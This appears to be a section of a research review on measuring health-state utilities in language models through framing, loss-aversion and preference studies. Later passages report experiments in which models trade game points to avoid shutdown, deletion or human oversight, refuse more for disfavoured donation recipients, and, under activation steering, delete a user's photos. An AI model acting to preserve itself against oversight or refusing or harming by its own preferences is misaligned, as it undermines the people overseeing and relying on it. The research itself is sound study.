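Preferences were less stable when the models had to look ahead. In a second task, they received job offers one at a time and could either accept a permanent wage or live on unemployment benefit and wait. The lowest wage a model accepts shows how much it values future income, much as an indifference point shows a utility. Gemma 3, the largest model in this task, nearly always had a clear switching point. But the discount factor calculated from a model's switching points (the value today of a dollar due next period) varied widely even when the task was described the same way, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 for nearly all models. Describing the task as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised Mistral Small 3.1's discount factor by 0.46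 and lowered Phi 4's by 0.38. A clear switching point therefore doesn't guarantee that the value calculated from it will stay the same when the details of the question change.

Even if a model's choices fit the same scale in every setting, all three readings would remain possible. A model that predicted what a typical person would choose could be as consistent as one with preferences of its own. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and they suspect this is because their training text overlaps. That fits the idea that the models learned to make similar predictions about people, though they could also have acquired similar preferences from the same text. Coherence does not make the values good either. *Revealed Rationality* points out that a model could satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

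## Do language models show framing effects and loss aversion?

Wording and loss aversion both affect how people value health states, but they may affect language models differently. Many models are very sensitive to wording, some more than people are. Most show little loss aversion when they choose between simple gambles for money. This evidence comes from choices about money, rescues and advice, so it can only suggest how these models would answer the standard gamble and the time trade-off.

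### Success or failure

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model gives different advice when the prompt words a 60% chance of success as a 40% chance of failure. They asked seven models whether a person should go ahead with each of 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. They gave each decision a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success, and the models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

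The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 22% for Qwen3-VL to 63% for GPT-4o mini. Answers almost never changed from "yes" to "no" (0.6%). In 1,301 of the 2,153 changes, the answer was "uncertain" when the question gave the chance of success and "no" when it gave the chance of failure. In another 681, it went from "yes" to "uncertain".

Little of this was random variation. When Zhang and colleagues repeated some of the questions with three of the models, two answers to the same wording differed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to opposite wordings.

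If a standard gamble counts "uncertain" as half a choice for each option, at least 92% of the changes would push the result in the same direction. A model told only the risk of death would require a higher chance of a cure before accepting the gamble, which would give the health state a higher utility. Wording affected the models' ratings of risk about five times as much at a 20% chance of success as at 80%. It may therefore matter less for mild health states, whose indifference points lie above 80%, although severity ratios are most sensitive to errors for these states.

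Stating both probabilities removed most of the effect. Answers then differed in 6.7% of cases, about as often as when the wording stayed the same. Instructing the models to look past the wording helped less, and answers still differed in 22.8% of cases. These results support stating both probabilities in the standard gamble prompt, as the earlier example does. The time trade-off has no probabilities, but a researcher can check whether "live seven years" and "give up three of ten years" produce the same choices.

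The wording of a question can also change a model's advice, even when the model has been given the evidence. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the abstracts of clinical trials and asked questions such as "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?" Two replies to the same positive question reached the same conclusion 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for replies to opposite questions. The difference is statistically clear but small compared with the 24% of pairs that disagreed when the wording stayed the same. It grew when the user repeated the same view over several turns. A prompt that asks a model for advice should therefore ask which option a patient should have, not whether the patient should accept or refuse the gamble.

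### Saved or lost

Wording has larger effects when a model must choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, as in the standard gamble. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used problems modelled on a classic one about a disease outbreak that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. In the loss wording, 400 people die for certain under the first programme. Across four such problems, each in both wordings, all six models chose the certain option much less often when they read about losses:

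| Model | Certain option, gain wording | Certain option, loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 |

A gap this large would make the results of a standard gamble unusable. Llama 4 Maverick's fall from 84% to 5% is a change of 4.6 in log-odds. On the choice curve from the earlier example, which has a slope of 17, an equal change would move the indifference point by 4.6/17 = 0.27. The same health state could then get a value of 0.78 with one wording and 0.51 with the other.

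Paraphrasing the prompt also changed the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, even when the numbers and the gain or loss framing stayed the same. The gap measured in a single framing test therefore can't be used to correct for framing in a prompt that is worded differently.

In another version, the models could first read up to four cards on matters such as the options' cost, timing and worst case. The gap shrank in 17 of 18 comparisons, but with four cards it was still 32 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 66 for GPT-4o mini. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, and those reasons, rather than less sensitivity to wording, may explain some of the shrinkage. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak problem, where the loss wording was that 400 people "will die for certain". These models may have recognised a textbook problem or reacted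 to the mention of death, which is part of every standard gamble.

Chandramouli and Gernand also surveyed 198 students. Those who had read at most one card chose the certain option 69% of the time in the gain problems and 49% in the loss problems. This gap of about 19 points looks smaller than any of the models', but the students always saw the gain problems first, and the two sets of problems covered different topics.

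*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) makes a closer comparison, giving the same choices between gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in text before answering, chose nearly the same way whether they read about gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their choices considerably, more than people did. The six models in the table all answered without reasoning first, so their large gaps fit this pattern.

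Reasoning models are thus more consistent respondents, but they are also less like people. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a hypothetical chooser who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. For people, the correlation was only 0.14, partly because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people tend not to choose that option. They compared related versions of open models and traced the split mainly to training in mathematical reasoning.

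### When the gamble comes with a story

Reasoning protects models less from framing effects when a story surrounds the numbers. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models a choice between a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky option, all with the same average payoff. Payne scored these choices 0, 1 and 2, then subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average score in the loss version. A positive result means the model took more risk when facing a loss, as prospect theory predicts.

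The difference ranged from 1.40 to 1.84 in a story about the last two minutes of a championship game. It was negative for every model in a story about changing careers, from −0.37 to −0.60, and close to zero in one about a business merger. The reasoning model o3 showed the same pattern, with a difference of 1.64 for the game and −0.48 for the career change. When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical symbols, every response from GPT-4o and o3 rated the options as equally good. Payne concludes that models learn attitudes to risk from the language people use in particular situations.

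The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The gain and loss versions of the championship story differ in situation as well as wording. The game is tied in the gain version, but the team is 15 points behind in the loss version. A team that far behind has good reason to gamble, and GPT-4o gave that reason. In the symbolic version, o3's working relied on the assumption that each point was worth the same as the last. If the prompt supplied that assumption, "equally good" was the correct answer.

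Still, the same odds and payoffs produced very different choices in different stories. A standard gamble also needs a story, so describing the gamble as an operation, an experimental drug or a lottery might change the result.

### How heavily do models weigh losses?

A model can be sensitive to the word "lose" without giving losses extra weight. To measure loss aversion directly, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered models coin flips that would win between $5 and $14 or lose between $5 and $14. The model could accept the bet or refuse it and get nothing. They then fitted an equation to the answers, with G for the possible gain and L for the possible loss:

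log-odds of accepting = β₀ + β_G G + β_L L

The model is equally likely to accept or refuse when the right side is zero, so:

G = −β₀/β_G − (β_L/β_G)L

λ is the slope −β_L/β_G. If β_G is 1 and β_L is −2, each extra dollar at risk requires two more dollars of possible winnings, so λ = 2.

The loss-aversion coefficient λ was close to 1 for two small Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Several models that answered immediately accepted more bets as the possible loss grew, which makes no sense as loss aversion. Fitting software will still return a λ for such a model, but that λ doesn't measure how the model values losses.

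Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found similarly weak loss aversion across nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their estimates of the loss aversion coefficient λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's classic estimate of 2.25 for people. Five of the nine models chose a gamble over a sure amount at least 94% of the time when the gamble's average payoff was higher. When the two were equal, most models usually took the sure amount. This small preference for certainty could slightly raise standard gamble utilities even in a model with no loss aversion.

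Money gambles may be a poor guide to the time trade-off, which involves no gambling. A closer parallel is the endowment effect, in which people demand more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it. Economists often attribute this to loss aversion. Tak and colleagues found the reverse in every model they tested. One Qwen3 model would pay an average of $7.89 for items such as a mug or an umbrella but would sell them for $5.17. The models may have been estimating a fair price. But if they gave up years of life as readily, their time trade-off utilities would be too low, whereas loss aversion makes people's too high.

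The same Qwen3 model also gave unusual answers about delayed payments. The longer the delay, the less extra money it chose as compensation, although a larger version of the model gave more typical answers. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model values later years along the usual human curve when they correct its time trade-off results.

### Why ratings and choices disagree

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how winning or losing various amounts would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. When each amount came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but equal losses only about halfway to the bottom.

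This asymmetry mostly disappeared when the models chose between gambles. The change resembles a response-scale effect in people, who rank better health above a holiday when they express the values in life expectancy but below it when they express them in money. If a model valued outcomes with a fixed λ, its ratings and choices should show the same imbalance between gains and losses.

Marks and Vollberg attribute the difference between ratings and choices to the fact that a choice involves comparing at least two outcomes, while a rating of one outcome does not. They tested this with GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 by listing all the amounts in one prompt. The preference for gains disappeared in GPT-5 nano, while Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly than gains. The disagreement between ratings and choices is therefore not evidence that a model holds two separate sets of values. However, the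 test covered only two models, and asking for a list of numbers may itself have encouraged them to spread their ratings out.

Listing the amounts together also changed the ratio between the ratings of large and small losses. The ratings followed a power curve with an exponent of roughly 0.2 when each amount had its own prompt and 0.98 in GPT-5 nano's list. Losing £10 is therefore rated 10^0.2 = 1.6 times as bad as losing £1 with the first exponent, and 9.5 times as bad with the second. Asking a model to rate health states one at a time could underestimate severity ratios just as badly. The standard gamble and time trade-off should be less vulnerable because every question contains a comparison, but they don't place a mild state beside a severe one, so this needs testing as well.

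### Do models have an attitude to risk, or copy one?

Models can show loss aversion after reading that people are loss averse. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) had GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 read the abstract of a scientific paper and then accept or refuse coin-flip bets. One abstract reported strong loss aversion in people, with a λ of 1.96. Another, from a reanalysis of the same data by Yechiam and colleagues, reported almost none. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after the first abstract and 1.04 after the second. It showed loss aversion after the first even though that paper presents loss aversion as a bias.

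The instructions were to answer using only the text provided, so GPT-4o may just have been following them. In another experiment, the models read about invented people who had either refused many of the bets or accepted most of them. The models' choices again moved towards the behaviour in the text. The number of people described, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference.

| Respondent and condition | λ |
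|---|---|
| People, classic estimate | 2.25 |
| Nine models choosing gambles (Marks and Vollberg) | 0.88 to 1.59 |
| GPT-4o with nothing to read | 1.09 |
| GPT-4o after an abstract reporting strong loss aversion | 1.79 |
| GPT-4o after an abstract reporting almost none | 1.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 after reading about loss-averse people | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 after reading about gain-seeking people | 0.93 to 0.94 |

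The copying could be illogical. Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, and told the models that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show that people favor Tenits as a currency, since 12 Tenits are worth more than 11 Tanas. The models still became more likely to take a guaranteed payment when it was in Tenits. This tendency weakened when following it would halve the average payoff, so the value of the options still affected their choices.

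A prompt about emotion can have an even larger effect. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3 to act afraid, it refused every coin flip, so no λ can describe its answers.

The main evidence for a stable attitude to risk is that reasoning models chose the higher average payoff even when order and wording changed. But a model that treated each gamble as an arithmetic problem would make the same choices, and the link to mathematical training that Ge and colleagues reported fits that explanation. One of Qwen3's reasoning traces also suggests that a model's choice can depend on how it interprets the question's purpose. Asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3 reasoned that an AI cannot receive money and that "Indifferent" was probably the correct answer, then chose the $30.

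Models seem to calculate by default unless context leads them to do otherwise, which fits the evidence better than a fixed attitude to losses. Health states would be a harder test of this habit because they don't come with amounts to multiply. A model choosing between severe pain and a 20% risk of death must first assign a value to the pain, and it may base that value on text about how people react to illness. A λ near 1 for money therefore doesn't show that λ would be near 1 for health.

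### How well can we measure probability weighting?

It is even less clear how language models weight probabilities. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3 took stated probabilities almost at face value when it reasoned first. Ge and colleagues fitted a weighting parameter γ, where 1 means no distortion, and got 0.81 for GPT-5.1 and 0.79 for people. GPT-5.1 therefore seemed to distort probabilities about as much as people did, though it otherwise chose like an ideal calculator. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of past outcomes, γ was 0.99 for GPT-5.1 and 0.92 for people.

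These figures are too uncertain to use as corrections. The experiment used variations on only three pairs of gambles, and if a model always makes the same choice on each pair, many values of γ can fit equally well. Another version of Ge and colleagues' equation fitted people's choices about as well but gave people a γ of 0.13 instead of 0.79. The researchers caution against reading the parameters as precise estimates.

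Their estimates of λ, the weight given to losses relative to gains, have a similar problem. In a choice between two losses, doubling λ doubles the difference in value between them, which makes the better option easier to pick. A respondent who made fewer random errors would produce the same pattern. To distinguish loss aversion from fewer errors, the researcher needs bets that combine a gain with a loss.

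### What a human correction would do to a model

The corrections for loss aversion and probability weighting assume that the respondent has these distortions. Suppose a model has neither and counts every year of life equally. It gives a mild state a utility of 0.95 and a severe state 0.40 by both methods, and both answers are right. The table shows what happens if a researcher corrects them with λ = 2 and, for the standard gamble, Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curves:

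| Correction | Disutility of mild state | Disutility of severe state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.60 | 12 |
| Time trade-off, human λ | 0.095 | 0.75 | 7.9 |
| Standard gamble, human λ and weighting | 0.22 | 0.74 | 3.4 |

The severe state is 12 times as bad for this model, but the corrected standard gamble puts it at only 3.4 times as bad. The correction also makes the two methods disagree when they had agreed before, which could lead the researcher to look for a bias that doesn't exist.

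Leaving the answers uncorrected would be equally wrong if the prompt had led the model to act like a loss-averse person. But a researcher who is predicting what people would choose may want that behaviour. Raw predictions should then match raw human answers, and any correction should be the same for both. For the other two readings, the researcher needs λ and the probability weighting for the particular model and prompt.

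Coin flips on years of life can measure the loss aversion coefficient, λ. The prompt might say that someone expects twenty more years in full health and can accept a gamble with an even chance of gaining six years or losing L years. If the model accepts when L is 4 and refuses when L is 5, λ lies between 6/5 = 1.2 and 6/4 = 1.5, assuming every year counts equally. The persona, final question and reasoning setting should match those in the valuation prompts, and the prompt should not describe how people usually answer. To measure probability weighting, the researcher can reuse the questions the Rotterdam students answered about guaranteed changes in lifespan, adding chances of 95% and 99% to cover mild states.

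Even a small λ is worth measuring because it changes the utility calculated from a model's answers. Marks and Vollberg's estimates for Kimi K2.5 ranged from 1.07 to 1.28, depending on what else was in the prompt. If a model judged seven healthy years equal to ten in pain, the corrected utility would be 0.69 with a λ of 1.07 and 0.65 with a λ of 1.28. When λ varies this much, researchers should report the resulting range of utilities.

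### Scale compatibility remains untested

None of these experiments tests scale compatibility. Marks and Vollberg compared ratings with choices, but they did not have a model express the same trade-off in two different units.

A researcher could adapt Bleichrodt and Pinto's migraine questions, which set a long life with frequent migraine against a shorter life with less of it. The researcher would first find the model's indifference points from separate choices between A and B, varying the years of life in one set of prompts and the days of migraine in another. Because the model answers these prompts with a letter, neither unit should get extra weight. The researcher would then ask the model to state each number directly. If answering in a unit gives that unit more weight, the stated years and the stated days should both be higher than the indifference points from the choices.

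## Do the numbers mean anything beyond the answers themselves?

The standard gamble and the time trade-off turn any consistent set of choices into a utility, even if the choices follow a rule unrelated to health. A utility therefore counts as a measurement only if it passes further tests. The three interpretations of a model's answer each need different evidence.

### Four tests of a measurement

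Suppose a model's choices give state 31141 a utility of 0.70 and the milder state 21211 a utility of 0.90. If these numbers mean anything beyond the answers themselves, the same protocol should give about the same numbers next week. They should change little when the question is presented differently but means the same thing, such as when the gamble comes first. If they came from the standard gamble, the time trade-off should give similar numbers, or the researcher should be able to explain the difference. The numbers should also predict choices that weren't used to calculate them. For example, ten years in 31141 are worth 7 QALYs at these utilities, so the model should prefer any life in 21211 that lasts longer than about 7.8 years (7/0.90).

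Repeating a question is the easiest test, but a model that always gave the same number would pass it without measuring anything. Many models pass because their answers hardly vary. Results on equivalent questions are mixed. Rewording a question from gains to losses mostly didn't change the answers of reasoning models, but it did change those of conversational models. Nobody appears to have compared the standard gamble with the time trade-off in a language model.

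A successful prediction proves more when the new task is very different from the original one, so predicting one more choice between two sentences proves little. People's questionnaire answers are useful mainly because they also help predict what people do elsewhere. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' answers do not predict their behavior elsewhere well. Models seemed to care more about a partner's payoff and about the environment on standard questionnaires than when they played strategic games.

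### What each reading needs

If the utility is a prediction about people, it has to be tested against human answers that the model could not have seen in training, and the model's numbers should match those answers in size as well as order. The life-story study by Abdel Haq and colleagues is the best evidence of this kind so far. This interpretation does not depend on whether the model wants anything.

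If the utility is a judgement about what is best for a patient, it should predict the model's advice. A model that gives a state 0.80 for a patient should recommend a curative operation when the risk of death is below 20% and advise against it when the risk is higher, even if the question comes from a worried patient in a separate conversation. In real cases, the exact risks are rarely known. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, deal with this by asking the model for its own probabilities as well as its decision, then calculating what weights on the possible harms would best explain its decisions. A researcher could compare those weights with the utilities. A close match would show that the model's judgement is consistent, though the judgement could still be wrong.

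The reading that the utilities reflect the model's own preferences needs the most evidence. The utilities should predict what the model does when it isn't asked what it prefers, and the other readings should not explain the answers equally well. One check is to compare the utilities from "for yourself" prompts with those from "most UK adults" prompts. If they match for every state, including unfamiliar ones, assuming a separate preference doesn't help explain the answers. If the model rates being unable to walk as much milder for itself than for people, that difference needs explaining, although the model may only be predicting what an AI would be expected to say.

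### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

People usually work harder for things they want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, published in June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models do the same. They started from the utility scales that had predicted 94% of left-out choices for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were saving different numbers of people of various religions or nationalities, saving animals, and enacting political policies. The scales were sensible in one basic respect, since saving more members of the same group nearly always had a higher utility.

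The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. For every comparison, a model wrote two entries for the same task. One entry would win funding for an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcomes. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and type of outcome, or 8,400 in all.

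The entries written for highly ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance. More than half did end in a tie. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage for the preferred outcome. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt:

| Entry | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% confidence interval |
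|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are world-class" | "You are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The last three rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could detect the difference. A plea for effort made the entries longer and richer in vocabulary, and improved the argument in essays and the fluency of translations. Promising a preferred outcome had no reliable effect on any of these qualities.

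Zhou and Ackerman tested several other explanations. The models were capable of writing better essays, since a plea for effort produced essays that easily beat the ordinary ones, but their essays for highly ranked outcomes did no better than the ordinary ones. Wider gaps in utility did not reliably produce more wins either. The win rate was 49.6% for the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps and 57.3% for the tenth with the largest, but it did not rise steadily in between. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

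### What the null result leaves open

The result rules out a large effect on these tasks, because even the top of the confidence interval, 53.6%, is far below what a plea for effort achieved. A researcher therefore can't assume that a high fitted utility works like a desire. Zhou and Ackerman also suggest that if these preferences do not motivate the models, the pleasant or unpleasant feelings that accompany motivation in people may be absent too.

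The models could still have preferences that affect something other than effort. Developers train them to help whoever is asking, so a model might do equally good work for any cause and still favour some causes when asked for a recommendation. It might also treat the sponsor as fictional, but that can't be the whole explanation, because harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did make the writing worse.

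The results for harmful outcomes are hard to interpret, however. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and did not place these causes on the models' utility scales. The worse writing could mean that extremely low utilities affect behaviour, or that the models have a trained reaction to dangerous topics. Ranking the harmful causes alongside the other outcomes would help distinguish these explanations. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most advanced models because of their cost.

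The null result is not evidence against the other two readings. A model can correctly predict that most people would choose seven healthy years over ten years in pain without writing a better essay when doing so would win someone those healthy years.

### Preferences do predict advice

For the fourth test, the strongest positive evidence comes from advice. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured five leading models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations. Each model chose between every pair of recipients and, separately, ranked 36 of them. The rankings from the two methods had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The models could also put the names in alphabetical order when asked, and that order was unrelated to their preferences, so they were not just listing names.

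In separate conversations, a simulated user asked for advice on where to donate:

| Behaviour | Correlation with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Recommending one of two recipients | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing more often for less preferred recipients | 0.57 to 0.83 |

Like Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found that the models' preferences had little effect on how well they worked. When correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One model was slightly less accurate, and two showed no difference. Preferences had no effect on longer, agentic tasks.

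The correlations with advice are impressive, but "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are very similar questions. A model could answer both by judging which recipient does more good. Slama and colleagues also told the models that the decision was subjective, which they concede may have given the models permission to use their own preferences. Refusing is less like choosing, so the correlations with refusals are more informative. Even so, a model might rank a controversial organisation low and decline to discuss it for the same reason, without the ranking causing the refusal.

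Models' preferences may affect their effort in some settings. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted with a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it. The evidence still supports checking a health-state utility against a model's advice first, rather than its effort.

### Trading points for pain

In the experiments so far, the outcome always affected someone other than the model. Keeling and colleagues instead stipulated a penalty for the model itself, borrowing a method from research on animals. An animal that tolerates more extreme temperatures to reach better food seems to weigh discomfort against pleasure, and biologists treat this as some evidence that it feels both.

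Nine models were told to score as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3. Their choice was their score, but choosing 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain". The pain ranged from 1 to 10 in one version and from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" in another, with 50 runs at each level. Without the pain, every model always chose 3.

As the pain got worse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Command R+ switched to avoiding it on both scales, while GPT-4o did so only on the numerical scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain of any intensity, perhaps because of training against harmful content. Such training could hide a model's sensitivity to how bad the pain is.

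The verbal pain scale produced some odd results. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but took the points when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in about three-quarters of runs at "extremely intense", with replies that mentioned self-harm, yet nearly always played at "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues suspect that these models did not order the words as intended. In a health-state experiment, the equivalent would be giving a worse state a higher utility.

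The switching points also can't be converted into utilities, because game points had no value outside the game and the models were instructed to score them. A switch therefore shows when stated pain outweighs that instruction. Keeling and colleagues concluded that their results did not make the models serious candidates for sentience, the capacity to have good or bad experiences, but did justify further research.

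### Trading points for survival

The word "pain" might trigger associations that models learned from human writing. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) therefore replaced it with events that could happen to an AI system: shutdown, deletion, less computing power, restricted capabilities and human oversight. A sixth version offered free time for choosing 2. The paper tested eight models on all six versions, for 48 combinations.

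Only five combinations, or 10.4%, met the paper's standard for a coherent trade-off. Four were abrupt switches and one was gradual. The 8.3% given in the paper's introduction counts only the abrupt switches. Another 26 combinations showed no trade-off. The strict standard required a statistically clear and fairly large change that never reversed as the threat grew. GPT-4o went from always taking the points to never taking them as deletion became more likely, but this counted as a weak trade-off because the change was irregular.

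The one gradual case is also doubtful. It came from Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices about restricted capabilities, but the prompt described the ends of the scale as no shutdown and the longest shutdown imaginable, so we can't tell which threat Gemini was responding to.

The deletion prompt closely resembles a standard gamble, because it states the chance that the model's weights will be deleted. If deletion is as bad as losing D points, the extra point for choosing 3 is worth the risk p as long as:

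1 > pD

Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a 40% risk and refused a 50% risk, so D would be between 2 and 2.5 points. Claude Opus 4.1 refused even a 10% risk, so D would be more than 10. Sonnet 4.5 is unlikely to have considered losing its weights about as bad as losing two points in a game. It may instead have followed a rule, such as avoiding any danger that is at least 50% likely, or it may have treated the threat as fictional. A clean switching point is therefore weak evidence that a model has valued the outcome in the question.

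Models might also avoid deletion only because it would stop them from scoring in later rounds. When Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that this was the final round, Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, which counts against that explanation for Gemini. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, but the estimated effect only moved from −0.20 to −0.16. This version had a fifth as many runs, so the smaller sample may explain the loss of significance. The researchers acknowledge that their cut-offs were somewhat arbitrary and that they could not deliver the outcomes they described.

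### Is there a pain signal inside the model?

Choices alone can't show whether a model represents pain as something happening to it. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pain signal in 25 open models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it reads. They averaged the activations for sentences about physical and emotional pain and subtracted the average for sentences about fear, anger, harmless sensations and other controls. The result is a direction, a pattern of activation that is stronger for pain. It separated pain from the controls well in every model. Sentences about painless injuries scored between the pain sentences and the controls, so the signal also slightly reflects injury.

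The signal rose when a user insulted the model or repeatedly rejected its work, and fell when the user described their own suffering. Of 21 kinds of conversation, those about a user's physical pain, such as a migraine or a broken arm, gave the lowest reading. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, the models wrote about worthlessness and failure and hardly mentioned bodies. The signal is therefore an uncertain check on the utility of a state like 31141, in which the pain is usually physical.

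The researchers then strengthened the signal in versions of Qwen 2.5 and offered them two buttons. The 32-billion-parameter version chose to delete the user's family photos rather than turn on a lamp in 83% of trials, compared with 0% normally. It chose to delete its own weights rather than turn on the lamp in 88% of trials. When one button promised relief and the other did nothing, the model chose relief less often with the signal strengthened (56%) than without it (86%). If the signal worked like pain, we might expect the model to try to stop it.

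These choices don't look like preferences. When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the model with the strengthened signal named the harmful button in answer to both questions for 52% of prompts. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the signal may resemble the passive despair of animals that cannot escape pain, or may simply disrupt decisions, and they do not interpret the model's choices as a preference for harm.

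The button experiments used one family of models, which the researchers had first trained not to deny having feelings. The effect also depended on altering the model's activations within a narrow range of strengths. At half the strength, most choices barely changed, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first. When users mistreated the model in conversation and the researchers did not alter its activations, it never chose the harmful button in 560 choices.

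An internal signal would support a health-state utility if it tracked how bad each state is, judging by the model's choices. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* explains that a signal that predicts preferences may only identify the topic. If a model prefers mathematics problems, for example, the signal may only be detecting mathematics. A signal of value should change when the context changes what the model prefers, even if the topic stays the same. For health states, a researcher could record the signal while the model considers severe pain lasting a day, a year or ten years, and check whether the signal changes with the model's choices.

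### Do the answers belong to a character?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the model values anything. People who avoid pain and fear death wrote the training text, so the answers might express their preferences, or those of the helpful assistant character the model plays, just as an actor's lines express Hamlet's grief rather than the actor's own.

This objection especially weakens the comparison with animals, such as lizards that endure heat for better food, because language models have learned from text how creatures in pain behave. Keeling and colleagues describe the possibility that a model represents how strongly pain motivates people and uses this to imitate them without being motivated itself. Looking inside the model does not settle whether this is happening, because the signal that Tagliabue and colleagues found could belong to the network, the assistant,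 a character in the prompt or whoever speaks next. Strengthening the signal might only make the model imitate someone in pain.

If the answers belong to a character, changing the character should change them. It often does, as with the "evil" persona, whose choices of tasks had little in common with the assistant's. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites several studies in which personas or examples in the prompt substantially changed the preferences a model expressed, but Slama and colleagues cite a study in which models' broad values stayed stable across personas. These findings may be compatible if broad values survive a change of character and particular trade-offs do not. In that case, a utility could change with the character, because it is a particular trade-off.

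One reply is that the character matters because it is the one people talk to. If the default assistant consistently treats severe pain as a mild harm, patients who ask it about surgery may get worse advice. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) similarly argues that models' values may shape how people handle trade-offs in everyday dilemmas as they come to rely on AI advice instead of advice from other people. These effects are a good reason to measure the default answers, but they support only the judgement reading, since the advice would have the same effects if the model had no preferences.

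The reply also assumes that people follow the advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment on charitable giving in which participants gave an average of £25.80 after talking to a language model, £28.30 after talking to a human adviser and £30.40 with no advice. The differences were not statistically significant. The averages could be similar even if advice led some people to give more and others less, and the experiment did not compare advisers with different values. Still, consistent advice from a model may not change what people do.

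Another reply is that people also partly construct their health-state utilities. If we accept their numbers anyway, it seems unfair to reject a model's numbers because they depend on the prompt.

This is a fair reply to anyone who demands that a model's answers reveal a fixed utility, since people's answers would fail that test too. But people mainly construct the number. Someone in severe pain who can't decide whether relief is worth two years of life or four still takes painkillers, sees a doctor and sleeps badly, however an interviewer words the question. We have no comparable evidence from a model's behaviour outside the prompts that the health state is bad for it at all.

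People can also discover that their answers were wrong. A healthy respondent who gives state 31141 a utility of 0.85 may later develop severe pain and find that 0.60 is closer. Researchers can compare the values of people who imagined a state with those of patients who live in it. A language model that answers "for yourself" will never be in state 31141, so no later experience can correct its answer.
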